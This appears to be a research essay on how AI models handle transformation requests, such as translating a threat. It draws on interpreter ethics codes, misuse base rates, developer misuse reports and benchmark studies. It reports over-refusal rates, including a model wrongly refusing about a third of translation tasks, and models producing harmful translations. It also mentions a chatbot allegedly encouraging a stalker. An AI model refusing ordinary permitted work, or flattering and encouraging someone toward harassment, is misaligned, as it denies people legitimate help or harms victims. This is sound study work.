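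For most other requests, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harms and benefits. Claude considers, among other things, how likely harm is given the plausible reasons for asking, how much its help adds to what is freely available, and how directly it would contribute to any harm. The availability of other translators therefore counts in favour of helping, but the fact that the user already has the text gets no special weight. Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. For the sentence about the daughter, those people include the sender, the mother, the interpreter and the novelist.

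On this approach, Claude would probably translate the bare sentence unless a large share of the people asking meant to send it. If the sender had explained the plan, Claude would probably decline, because Anthropic treats clear ill intent as a reason to withhold help Claude would otherwise give. Anthropic's usage policy also forbids using Claude to harass or intimidate anyone, so the sender would be breaking its rules whether or not they explained the plan.

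The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids users to generate or distribute content that facilitates harassment, intimidation or abuse, with exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific, artistic and some other purposes. The sender clearly breaks this rule. The novelist can point to the artistic exception, and the mother does not facilitate abuse by finding out what a message means.

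Google's guidelines for its Gemini app do cover outputs. They say Gemini should not generate text that constitutes a threat against a person, though they recognise that context matters. A strict reading could rule out the Spanish sentence no matter who asks for it. A more sensible reading would allow the mother's translation, because text that explains a threat to its recipient does not itself threaten her. But she would be relying on Gemini to distinguish explaining a threat from making one, whereas under OpenAI's exception the model should translate what she has pasted in without working out who she is.

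## What human translators and interpreters do with threats

Professional bodies for translators and interpreters have written rules that apply to handling other people's threats. Interpreters work with speech or sign language, and translators with written text. Two of their duties seem to conflict when the message is a threat. A court interpreter has to render it in full, however vicious it is, while a translator is supposed to turn down work that would harm the public.

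### The duty to render everything

Interpreters in American federal courts take an oath and become officers of the court for the length of the assignment. The *Code of Ethics* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida contains their national standards, which require an interpretation that "preserves the level of language used without altering, omitting, or adding anything". Translating a crude English threat into polite Spanish would break this rule, as would adding an explanation of what the speaker probably meant.

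In *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, a template state courts can borrow from, Hewitt tells interpreters to render every statement, even an obscene or incoherent one, and to convey the speaker's emotional emphasis without acting it out. His reasons are that the English version has to reflect exactly what a witness said in another language, and that a person who speaks no English should be on an equal footing with everyone else in the room.

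The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) applies much the same rule outside court. Under its code (AUSIT, 2012), members "do not soften, strengthen or alter the messages being conveyed", and interpreters relay even obvious lies as spoken. A working group has been reviewing the code since August 2025, according to NAATI's *AUSIT Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct Review*. In the United States, police often require interpreters to follow the code of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT), according to a library page on NAJIT's *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities*.

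Interpreters may be able to leave a case they find intolerable. AUSIT members should decline an assignment, or offer to withdraw, if their beliefs would make it hard to stay impartial. Hewitt suggests that an interpreter who has survived a sexual assault may wish to be excused from similar cases. These rules protect the quality of the interpreting, but don't give interpreters a veto over what people say.

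### Whether IAPTI requires translators to refuse

The duty to refuse has much less support. People usually cite the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI), as Chu and colleagues do when they argue that models should stop when a harmless task contains harmful text. They say IAPTI requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession, such as texts about making weapons.

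IAPTI's *Code of Ethics* has no rule about weapons, threats or other harmful text. The closest provision is article 2.4, which bars members from joining in practices that may favour "actions which are detrimental to the public interest", the law or their profession. The articles on turning down work cover quality, deadlines, working environment and method.

Article 2.4 could still require a refusal. A translator who supplies the Spanish sentence knowing that the sender means to frighten the mother is arguably taking part in a practice that favours a crime. But the article applies to what the work would help someone do, so it gives the translator no reason to refuse the same sentence when the mother, the police interpreter or the novelist asks for it. It is decent support for refusing a user who has revealed a harmful plan, but poor support for a rule that a model should refuse whenever a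 request contains harmful text.

Other translators' associations also use broad language. Under the Italian association AITI's *Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct* (2013), members work "in the interests of peace, security, justice" and several other values. A translator would find it hard to decide how to handle a single sentence from that wording. In *Moral ambiguity*, McDonough Dolmaya (2011) studied seventeen such codes, partly to see whether they dealt with the problems translators are likely to meet. The paper's subtitle refers to the codes' "shortcomings".

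On this reading of article 2.4, the two duties mostly don't conflict, because one covers whether to take a job and the other covers how to do it. A translator who learns what the sender is planning can refuse the job, but one who accepts it can't quietly soften the threat. AUSIT lets translators raise a concern with the client, for example about discriminatory language in the source text, unless the client needs an exact certified reproduction.

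### Animator, author and principal

When a court interpreter says "I know where your daughter goes to school" in Spanish, nobody in the room thinks the interpreter knows this. AUSIT has its interpreters speak in the first person, so "I" refers to the person they are interpreting. Pym (2011), in *The translator as non-author, and I am sorry about that*, calls this the "alien I". He argues that translation, in its dominant form today, doesn't oblige translators to take responsibility for their words in the way that authors can.

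Pym draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who thought the everyday idea of a "speaker" was too crude. Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, divided it into three roles:

- The animator produces the words, and is in Goffman's phrase "the sounding box in use".
- The author has "selected the sentiments that are being expressed" and the words that express them.
- The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say".

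In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles. Different people fill them when a clerk reads out a deposition or an interpreter translates a speech as the speaker delivers it. Goffman found the second case interesting because someone other than the speaker has often written the speech. A president may then be the principal, a speechwriter the author and the interpreter the animator.

In the running example, the sender is the author and principal of the English sentence. The translator chose the Spanish words, including the formal or familiar "your", but not the sentiment, and so is the author of the wording only. If the sender then texts the translation to the mother, the sender is also its animator, and the translator has never addressed her.

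Goffman's roles describe how talk works but don't settle who is to blame. Someone who reads out a ransom demand over the phone for a kidnapper is only the animator, but still bears some guilt. It seems more reasonable to judge translators by what they knew of the principal's purpose. A translator who has heard the sender's plan and helps anyway shares responsibility for the threat, and shares more of it if the mother could not have understood the English. A translator who reasonably believes that the client is a novelist isn't responsible. One who strongly suspects a threat and avoids asking falls somewhere in between, rather like the reckless speaker in *Counterman*.

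Paraphrasing a threat gives the translator a larger share of the authorship than correcting its spelling, which leaves the sender's words in place. A translator who recasts an angry outburst as a calm warning chooses the words that will frighten the mother. The calm may be what frightens her, so the translator also chooses some of the sentiment. Mead, in *Action and Interaction in Interpreting*, sees a milder form of this in conference work and warns that interpreters who become too glib at improving on a speech risk changing its substance as well as its form.

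The professional codes don't excuse an interpreter who strengthens a threat. AUSIT doesn't hold its members responsible for the content of a message, but it does hold them responsible for its "complete and accurate transfer", and a strengthened threat is not an accurate transfer. So a developer can reasonably compare a model that translates a threat to an interpreter, but a model that rewrites one is closer to a ghostwriter. Even tidying the grammar goes beyond what AUSIT allows in court, where interpreters must keep hesitations and unclear statements as they are.

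### When an interpreter learns of planned violence

Suppose a defendant waiting outside a courtroom tells the interpreter that he will be at the girl's school on Friday with a knife. Interpreters must keep what they learn at work confidential, and their professional codes differ on whether a threat like this is an exception.

In Minnesota, an interpreter who learns of "probable imminent harm to someone" should tell the presiding judge immediately, under the commentary to Minnesota Court Rules' *Canon 5. Confidentiality* (1996). Hewitt recommends that the interpreter tell a judicial authority not involved in the case and ask for advice about the conflict of duties. The Iowa Judicial Branch's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators* (2017) permits but does not require disclosure, and only if the interpreter is reasonably certain it is necessary to prevent imminent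 death or bodily harm. Any disclosure must be made to the defendant's lawyer, if there is one.

Elsewhere the exception is narrower or missing. The American federal standards state no exception for harm. Queensland Courts (2025) allows disclosure only if the information is already public or the client has waived legal privilege. AUSIT permits disclosure if the client agrees or the law requires it, and tells interpreters in places such as hospitals to follow the local safety rules. IAPTI allows disclosure only when force majeure makes it unavoidable, which doesn't clearly cover a threat of violence.

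The privilege that protects conversations between a defendant and a lawyer extends to the interpreter who helps them talk, as NAJIT's *What is “privilege”?* explains, but it has an exception for a client's "imminent and credible plan or intention to commit a crime". An exception limited to imminent harm would not cover the confession in NAJIT's *Let’s Test Your Ethics*, where an interpreter hears a client admit to a serious past crime unrelated to the case. Reporting it could breach confidentiality and damage the client's relationship with the lawyer, while silence leaves the crime unreported and may leave its victims unaware.

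The three state-court codes that allow disclosure direct the interpreter to a judge, a court authority or a lawyer. They don't suggest warning the mother directly. The interpreter must still translate the remark, but may also report it. An AI company can do both too, since its staff can report a user to the police after the model has translated the text. But the user may have sent the threat by then, whereas the interpreter in the corridor is still standing next to the defendant.

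### The Mehanna case

Chu and colleagues also cite the prosecution of Tarek Mehanna as an example of how people who mishandle harmful material in an otherwise legitimate task can incur legal liability. The prosecution relied on his translations, but the convictions may not have.

Mehanna, an American citizen, lived with his parents in Sudbury, Massachusetts. In February 2004, when he was 21, he flew to the United Arab Emirates with two associates and went on to Yemen with one of them to look for a terrorist training camp. They spent a week there but didn't find one. The following year he began translating Arabic material into English and posting it on at-Tibyan, a website for people sympathetic to al-Qa'ida. Some of the material came from al-Qa'ida itself.

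Prosecutors brought seven charges against Mehanna. Three were for false statements to the FBI. Another three were for conspiring to provide material support to al-Qa'ida, conspiring to provide it to terrorists, and providing or attempting to provide it. These rested on both the Yemen trip and the translations, which prosecutors called a "service" to al-Qa'ida. The seventh charge, conspiring to kill people abroad, rested on the trip alone. After a trial of about 37 days, the jury convicted him on every count, and the court sentenced him to 210 months.

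The trial judge told the jurors that promoting al-Qa'ida's aims independently was not a crime under the material-support law. The translations would count only if Mehanna had made them in coordination with the group or at its direction. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which supported his appeal, describes them on its *United States v. Mehanna (Amicus)* page as a religious text and the subtitles of a publicly available video. It says he neither translated them at a terrorist organisation's request nor gave them to one. The jurors didn't have to say which theory they accepted.

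The appeal court upheld Mehanna's convictions in *United States of America v. Tarek Mehanna* (Selya, 2013). It found nothing wrong with the judge's instructions, and found the evidence about Yemen ample on its own. Under an earlier Supreme Court ruling, a verdict with two possible factual grounds stands if the evidence supports either of them. The court therefore had "no occasion to examine the factual sufficiency" of the translations, and did not decide whether Mehanna had committed a crime by translating anything.

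Commentators disagreed about the ruling's value as a free-speech precedent. One writer at Lawfare, a website on national security law, thought the court had ensured the case would not become the precedent many expected. Margulies (2013), in *The First Circuit and the First Amendment*, replied that the ruling offered more guidance than that. It does offer some guidance, since the court endorsed the coordination test and rejected Mehanna's proposal that a translator must have a direct connection to the group.

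None of this applies directly to someone who translates a threat for a jealous ex-boyfriend, because the material-support law is about terrorism. Mehanna also chose his texts and published them himself, which a translator working for a client doesn't do. The coordination test is still a useful comparison. Even with al-Qa'ida propaganda, whether translation could be a crime depended on the translator's relationship with the people behind the text, so an academic could have legally subtitled the same video.

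### How far the comparison with a model holds

The comparison with a human interpreter is strongest when the model has the information an interpreter would have. If a police force sets up a model to translate evidence and says so in the model's instructions, the model is in much the same position as the police interpreter in the running example. It should translate the sentence about the daughter in full, without softening the threat. The codes are good evidence that a threat in the source text is not by itself a reason to refuse.

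Court interpreters can leave the content to others partly because a judge and lawyers are listening. If a defendant threatens a witness, an accurate interpretation lets the judge act. The interpreter also knows who is speaking and to whom. In Queensland, the parties' lawyers should brief interpreters on the nature of the case beforehand and give them the relevant documents. But a model that gets a bare request in a chat window to put one sentence into Spanish may have no briefing, and the mother isn't there to object.

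Interpreters are also supposed to be impartial between the people they interpret for. A model serves a user, and when that user is the sender, the recipient doesn't know the conversation is happening.

A freelance translator who works by email is a closer match for the model than a court interpreter is. Such a translator may never meet the client and may receive a short text without explanation. But AUSIT tells translators to "ascertain the intended purpose of the translation" before they start. This is mostly for practical reasons, since a translation for a court file needs a different style from one for a novel, but the answer would also help to distinguish a novelist from someone who intends to send the threat. Under OpenAI's approach, the model translates the bare sentence with a translator's neutrality but doesn't first ask what it is for, as a translator normally would.

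It is unclear how much the question would achieve, since a sender can lie to a translator as easily as to a model, and AUSIT doesn't ask translators to investigate the answer. Having to deal with a person may matter more, because hiring a translator means showing the threat to a stranger who might remember it and talk to the police. A chat model probably feels more private, even if the company keeps a record.

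The largest difference is that a translator judges one client, while a developer sets a policy for everyone who sends the same words. A translator who is uneasy about a client can turn down that job, and the mother can still go to another translator or even the same one. A model trained to refuse the sentence when it comes without context refuses all four people, and no professional code covers a developer's decision to train it that way.

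## How often these requests are misused

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of transformation requests made to threaten or harass someone. Usage studies show roughly how many transformation requests there are, and AI companies have described some of the abusers they caught. Neither gives a base rate, the share of a given kind of request that is made for abuse.

The rate of misuse depends on which requests are counted. People who intend to send a threat might make only one in a million of all transformation requests, which include landlords' letters and messy contact lists, but half of the requests to translate a threat. The rate across all requests measures the size of the problem for a company. The rate among requests with a threatening source text is more relevant to how a model should respond to such a text, like the sentence about the daughter.

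### Why nobody has a count

A content filter alone can't count misuse, because it scores what a text contains regardless of what the user means to do with it. The sender and the mother paste in the same sentence, so both requests get the same score. That score may well be low, because the sentence doesn't mention violence.

The closest figure to a published rate comes from Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, but it isn't a close match. They analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, held on public test sites between April and August 2023. OpenAI's moderation filter had put 1.10% of the 1.5 million user messages in its harassment and hate categories. The researchers also built a detector for phrases hostile to the model, then checked 223 messages that only OpenAI's filter had flagged. Of these, 8.1% were aimed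 at the model. Most of the rest asked it to compose toxic material, such as racist stories and jokes, rather than transform existing text.

When Zeng and colleagues checked their detector, they counted translation requests and quoted text as false alarms, which made sense because they were studying how people treat chatbots. Their main estimate, that 0.90% of messages mistreat the model, therefore leaves out threats to other people that users paste in for translation.

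The 1.10% figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of harassment. It could be too high because test sites attract people who want to see what a model will say. The researchers warn against reading their rates as base rates for ordinary products. It could be too low because the filter can miss veiled threats and messages that look harmless, such as a birthday greeting to someone who has asked for no contact.

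There may be no single rate of misuse. The share of conversations containing a message flagged for harassment ranged from 0.54% for the model claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b. Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the kind of user each model attracted, because it was already present in people's opening messages, before the model had replied. Misuse rates probably differ at least as much between a translation app for tourists and a model advertised as uncensored. A company whose models refuse to produce threats may also see few requests for them because the senders have gone elsewhere.

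Misuse is also hard to measure because the harm happens outside the AI company's view. The company has the request and the output but usually can't tell whether the user sent anything. OpenAI found accounts, probably in China, drafting flattering emails to American officials and policy analysts, but could not establish whether the emails were sent. The recipient has only the message and rarely knows that a model was involved. Police who seize a phone could match the request to the message, but if they already have the threat and know who sent it, they have little reason to ask whether a model helped word it.

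Public collections of AI failures, such as the AI Incident Database, depend largely on news reports, so an event gets in only if somebody knew that AI was involved and a journalist wrote about it. They are useful for finding examples but can't show how often misuse happens.

A company with complete records could estimate misuse better than any outsider. It could draw a random sample of transformation requests, pick out those with threatening source texts, and read the surrounding conversations. But those conversations would often be short. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found that translation conversations averaged 1.35 turns, against 3.13 for tutoring. In most of them the company would have only one instruction and one text, so even a careful reviewer would have to label many threats "purpose unknown".

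### How many transformation requests there are

The total number of these requests is much easier to estimate than the number misused. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and a team of economists and OpenAI researchers, used a model to sort ChatGPT messages by topic. It classified 10.6% of use as editing or critiquing text the user had provided and 4.5% as translation, about 15% in total (figures reprinted in *How2Everything*, 2026). The study also counted more than 260 million messages a day about tutoring and teaching, or 10.2% of all messages. That implies about 2.5 billion messages a day overall, including about 380 million for editing or translation.

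Other collections of conversations give different shares, partly because they come from different users:

- Among 37,845 conversations from Australia, Ma and colleagues classed 9.06% as translation, the most common of their detailed categories, and 8.07% as editing or critiquing supplied text.
- In two public collections that *How2Everything* sorted into the same categories, translation ranged from 1.4% to 6.4% and editing from 6.5% to 13.2%.
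- *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) puts "Translation and Language" at 2.9% of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot among its less active users, and slightly higher among busier ones.

None of these categories matches transformation requests exactly. Some of the 10.6% doesn't belong, because critiquing a text is advice. Summarising falls under a different heading, and some formatting probably counts as data analysis. Most of the texts were probably essays, job applications and the like rather than messages to a particular person.

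OpenAI's newer *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but sorts messages only into broad topics such as writing. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing had fallen from 34% to 24% of messages within a year, so 15% may now be too high for editing and translation. But the total has probably grown. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than one billion ChatGPT users and lists writing among the three leading uses. Hundreds of millions of transformation requests a day is still a reasonable estimate for ChatGPT alone.

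At that volume, even a tiny rate of abuse involves a lot of people. If one request in a million came from someone sending threats or harassment, there would be about 380 such requests a day.

The Australian study can't be used to estimate the number of senders. It used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to a chatbot. The public version leaves out conversations that a filter marked as toxic, including many that a researcher would need.

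### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) puts translation, modifying code and creating a website in a "gray zone" of requests that can be innocent or abusive depending on context. The company says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single interactions. By October 2025, it had reported on more than 40 networks since it began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024.

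OpenAI has since described further cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). The table shows the cases most relevant to transformation requests. The names in quotation marks are OpenAI's, except for "Cyber special operations", which is the user's term.

| Case | Operation | Source text | Targets | Report |
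|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam, probably from Cambodia | Translation from Chinese | A staged group chat among fake investors | People with US phone numbers | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| "False Witness" | Translation in both directions | Private messages between scammers and victims | People who had already lost money to fraud | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| "Date Bait" | Translation | Manipulative messages pressing for payment | Indonesian men looking for dates | OpenAI, February 2026 |
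| "Cyber special operations" | Editing and polishing | Internal status reports | Chinese dissidents and Japan's future prime minister | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Extracting usernames, adding and removing links, formatting for worksheets | Social media data | The American public and Chinese dissidents | OpenAI, June 2026 |

The scams are the clearest examples of delivery. In "False Witness", people posing as lawyers and American officials offered to recover money that victims had lost to earlier scams, then charged them fees. OpenAI found that the scammers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets. Some requests asked for a reply in "American English" or in a lawyer's style, which may count as composing. As in the running example, the scammers used a model because they couldn't otherwise write convincingly to their victims. But a scammer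 usually wants to be believed and paid, while the sender in the running example wants to frighten the mother.

"Cyber special operations" involved much worse harassment but a less direct use of the model. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without the model's help.

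The user also asked for edits to other reports, which described attacks on individual critics. Operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. They claimed to have filed thousands of complaints against another dissident's X account after provoking him into arguments. According to the user, operators once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

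Polishing a status report about this is a transformation request, but it isn't laundering as defined earlier. The edited text was a record of the work for other people in the organisation, and the editing didn't disguise or deliver a message to Jie or anyone else. The posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models. OpenAI got much of the information it later published about the campaign from the edited text.

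Much of the transformation in these reports was office work of this kind. In "Date Bait", scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. In another operation, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, a Russian speaker asked for an English translation of instructions on running fake accounts, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan.

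The June 2026 case is harder to classify. Operators working for Chinese provincial governments used ChatGPT to extract usernames and put them into worksheets, a task similar to OpenAI's own example of turning an alumni directory into a table. They also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, but the models refused to write personal attacks on him. OpenAI doesn't say whose usernames the operators extracted. The worksheets could have served as a list of targets if the usernames belonged to critics, or as routine record-keeping if they belonged to the operators' own fake accounts.

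Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop lists the report's seven areas of harm, which include influence operations, surveillance and fraud. Harassment isn't a separate area, although surveillance and influence operations can involve it. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's warning that the published cases "aren't typical misuse" but are among the most notable.

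That warning probably applies to OpenAI's reports as well. Investigators who look for patterns find people who use a service heavily, and companies tend to publish cases that are large, new or connected to a government. A man who translates one sentence to frighten his former wife meets none of those conditions, so the absence of similar cases from the table is only weak evidence that they are rare.

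### A rough comparison with scams

OpenAI has published figures that allow a rough estimate for scams, but not for threats. In October 2025 it said that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams "millions of times a month", up to three times as often as others were using it for scams. If "millions" means about three million, scammers were using it at least a million times a month. OpenAI said most of the scammers' interactions were relatively simple tasks such as translation. ChatGPT was then handling about 11 billion editing and translation messages a month, so scammers would account for very roughly one in 10,000.

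That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. OpenAI did not explain how it made the comparison or whether it counted messages or whole conversations, and it can count only the scams it recognises.

Threats and harassment are probably rarer than scams among translation requests. Scam centres employ people full time to write to strangers in countries whose languages they may not speak. Most people who stalk or threaten someone know the victim and usually share a language with them, so they have less use for translation, though they may still want help with grammar or tone. An estimate of translation's role based on scam cases would therefore probably be too high for harassment between individuals.

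### Stalking cases that involve a chatbot

Court cases are the best public evidence about individuals. The most prominent is that of Brett Dadig, the Pittsburgh man whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged to continue his podcast. In the conversations as described, he did not give ChatGPT any text to rework or receive any text to send. The case would have involved a misused paraphrase request if he had pasted in one of his rants and asked for a calmer version to email to one of the women he was accused of harassing.

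Counting Dadig's case as a transformation request would inflate the rate of misuse and suggest the wrong remedy. Refusing to translate or reword threats would not have changed the model's replies to him, though a model less inclined to flatter him might have helped.

The cases of Farhan Ali and Darren Zhou, described earlier, aren't known to have involved a transformation request either. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and long, confiding conversations are more likely to come to light, because investigators will notice weeks of messages to a chatbot about a woman and prosecutors will quote them. A request to translate one sentence into Spanish leaves very little record, and a prosecutor who can show that a defendant sent a threat doesn't need to prove how he translated it.

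### What rates are plausible

It would be surprising if more than 1% of all transformation requests were made to threaten or harass. On sites that attracted troublemakers, OpenAI's filter flagged 1.10% of messages for harassment or hate, and many of the flagged messages asked for new material. The filter can miss veiled threats, so this figure isn't a firm upper limit. The comparison with scams suggests a rate well below one in 1,000. Nothing published rules out a rate as low as one in ten million, which would still be about 38 requests a day on ChatGPT. Anywhere in this range, most of the requests an automatic detector flagged could be innocent.

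The available evidence is consistent with almost any rate of misuse for requests whose source text is plainly a threat. Chu and colleagues had a model write 1,357 harmful texts, attached them to ordinary tasks, and tested other models on the resulting requests. Because every request was harmful by design, the experiment doesn't measure how often people make such requests.

When a threat crosses a language barrier, the sender may have it translated before sending it. If not, the recipient or someone helping them will probably ask for a translation. The proportion of these requests that are misuse therefore depends largely on how often senders translate their own threats. Interpreters, researchers, moderators and novelists also ask for translations of threats for legitimate reasons, which lowers that proportion.

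The rate of misuse also depends on whether one counts people or requests. Suppose 95 people each ask for a translation of one threat they have received, and five harassers each ask for translations of 50 threats of their own. The harassers are 5% of the users but make 250 of the 345 requests, or 72%. Such an imbalance is quite possible, since Billy Counterman sent hundreds of messages to one woman. The rate per request would then be a poor guide to how many innocent people a refusal affects.

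The rate of misuse must also vary with the operation. The mother and the police interpreter both have good reason to ask what a threat means in Spanish, but neither has any reason to ask for its grammar to be corrected or its tone made more convincing. Novelists and people who have reconsidered an angry draft also want such edits, but people sending threats are probably a much larger share of those who want them than of those who want a translation.

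## What models do when a harmless task contains abusive text

Researchers have tested how models handle ordinary tasks on harmful text that the user supplies, but they disagree about the right reply. Chu and colleagues count it as a failure when a model translates such a text, while a group at Macquarie University in Sydney usually counts a refusal as the failure.

### How Chu and colleagues ran their test

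Chu and colleagues generated harmful texts with an uncensored model, one trained to comply with any request, because collecting them from the internet would have been slow. The model wrote harmful questions in ten categories covered by OpenAI's moderation filter, including hate, self-harm and threatening harassment. The researchers kept 50 questions in each category and had the model answer each one five times. The filter flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers, which the researchers used as source texts. These averaged 311 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), or roughly 230 words.

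The researchers attached every text to nine tasks. Three were transformation requests: translating the text into traditional Chinese, polishing it and summarising it. Three others were to extend the text, explain it with examples or write a story based on it. The rest were to write posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's style or on its topic, or to give advice on spreading its ideas to the public.

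Nine models each produced 12,213 replies, which OpenAI's filter labelled as harmful or harmless. On a sample of 600 replies, the filter agreed with human annotators about 81% of the time. A reply labelled harmless may be a refusal, but the model may also have softened the text or written gibberish, or the filter may have missed the harm.

### What the models produced

On average, the nine models produced harmful output for 51.2% of the texts when asked to translate them, 40.0% when asked to summarise them and 31.9% when asked to polish them. The posts about the invented ethnic group were harmful less than 10% of the time. The models differed a lot. Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful translations of 95.6% of the texts, compared with 61.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

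Nearly all the harmful content in the translations came from the user's text. Another model rated each harmful reply from 1 to 5 for how closely it followed its source, and the translations averaged 4.94. The 51.2% figure therefore mostly measures how often a model translated faithfully enough for the filter to flag the result.

Only 46 of the 1,357 texts are threatening harassment. The table shows how many of the nine tasks produced harmful output for the average text.

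| Model | All texts | Threatening harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 3.94 | 4.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.20 | 4.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.50 | 4.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.04 | 2.28 |
| Vicuna | 3.87 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Gemma | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2's score for threats corresponds to 210 harmful replies out of 414. Only three of the nine tasks are transformation requests, so at least a third of the harmful replies must have come from the other six, which include extending the text and writing a story from it. Some of these may have been explanations, which OpenAI's transformation exception allows as a form of analysis, but there are too many for explanations to account for all of them.

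The three newest models produced harmful output more often for threats than for the average text, while the six older ones did so less often. Chu and colleagues call GPT-5.2 "measurably less safe" than GPT-4 Turbo and conclude that newer models don't necessarily handle such texts more safely. But the version they tested dates from December 2025. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published the October Model Spec, in which it tells models to carry out many such requests. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been doing what OpenAI wanted, at least for the translations and summaries. The experiment doesn't show whether a model overlooked a threat or recognised it and translated it anyway.

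The results for self-harm instructions suggest that the newer models distinguish somewhat between types of harmful text. Gemini 3 Pro produced harmful output on an average of 0.61 of the nine tasks for these texts, against 4.17 for threats. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 also scored lower on them than on threats, by smaller margins. Developers may worry more about text that could endanger the user than about text that frightens somebody else, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

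The low figure for polishing may be an underestimate, because the filter could have scored some texts as harmless after the model removed the insults. Chu and colleagues did not test encoding or formatting.

### Asking for a safety check first

In a smaller test, Chu and colleagues told models to check the text for violations before translating it. They used the 94 texts in the hate category, labelled the replies by hand and reported figures for the six older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had given a harmful translation every time, now did so for 27.7% of the texts. The rate for the other five models fell below 5%. In more than 93% of cases, the models' actions matched their own verdicts on the text.

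Chu and colleagues conclude that models can tell harmful text from harmless text but don't always use this ability, and so become "unwitting accomplices". Recognition is probably part of the explanation. But all 94 texts were hateful, so a model that labeled every text harmful would have scored just as well.

The evidence also does not establish that the model is "unwitting." An instruction to look for violations implies that the model should stop if it finds one. Without that instruction, a model might notice the hatred and still translate it because the user asked for a translation, just as a court interpreter knowingly translates a witness's swearing.

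This kind of check also uses only the text, so it can't distinguish the sender of a threat from the mother or the police interpreter.

### Refusal as the error

In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models released in 2024 to decode texts in various ciphers and codes. For each cipher or code, they used 78 innocuous texts, 100 harmful questions, such as how to make a bomb, and 100 harmful answers, most of which contained only the opening words.

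They count a refusal to decode a question as an error, because decoding it shows the user only what somebody asked. They want the model to withhold decoded answers, which could give the user dangerous instructions. They recommend two safeguards. The first checks the input and, if it detects harmful text, warns the model to be careful instead of refusing. The model then attempts the task, and the second safeguard withholds any output that is harmful in itself.

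None of the five models behaved as recommended, which would have meant decoding harmful questions about as often as innocuous texts and almost never decoding harmful answers. On the four easiest codes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 71% of the innocuous texts, 46% of the harmful questions and 51% of the harmful answers. GPT-4o's rates differed little, at 48%, 42% and 47%. Some of these gaps may come from decoding mistakes, because the measure required every character to be right.

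The researchers then added a safeguard in which GPT-4o judged whether its own output was harmful. With this safeguard, GPT-4o still decoded 48% of the innocuous texts, but only 6% of the harmful questions and 2% of the harmful answers. This is better evidence that the model recognizes harmful text than the safety check in Chu and colleagues' study, because it includes innocuous texts for comparison. Chu and colleagues would presumably call the drops for both harmful questions and harmful answers a success. Maskey and colleagues welcome the drop for answers but count the drop for questions as over-refusal.

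It isn't obvious where a threat belongs in this scheme. Like a decoded harmful question, a decoded threat shows the reader what somebody wrote and gives no instructions. But if the reader is the target of the threat, the decoded text itself harms her, even when she requested the decoding.

### False refusals by task

In their next, broader study, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) define over-refusal as refusing a benign task "irrespective of the sensitivity or harmfulness of the underlying content". They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 3,725 prompts covering twelve tasks. The table shows the share of prompts that the model wrongly refused, by their definition, for some of the tasks they call benign.

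| Task | Prompts | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49 | 36.7% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 47 | 27.7% |
| Picking out keywords | 645 | 24.0% |
| Drafting a message from supplied content | 186 | 6.5% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 186 | 1.6% |
| Decoding a cipher | 60 | 0% |
| Answering a question from a supplied passage | 30 | 0% |

The translation figure is based on 18 refusals, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 50%. Llama may have failed to detect what the encoded texts were about, so the zero for decoding doesn't show that it identified decoding as harmless.

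The researchers left rephrasing out of the table because they don't consider it benign. In their example, a user asks for a more persuasive version of a call to bomb civilian infrastructure. They are right to separate this from translation, since a model that makes a text more persuasive contributes something of its own. But many rephrasing requests are for something milder, such as a politer version of an angry draft, and it seems wrong to exclude those too.

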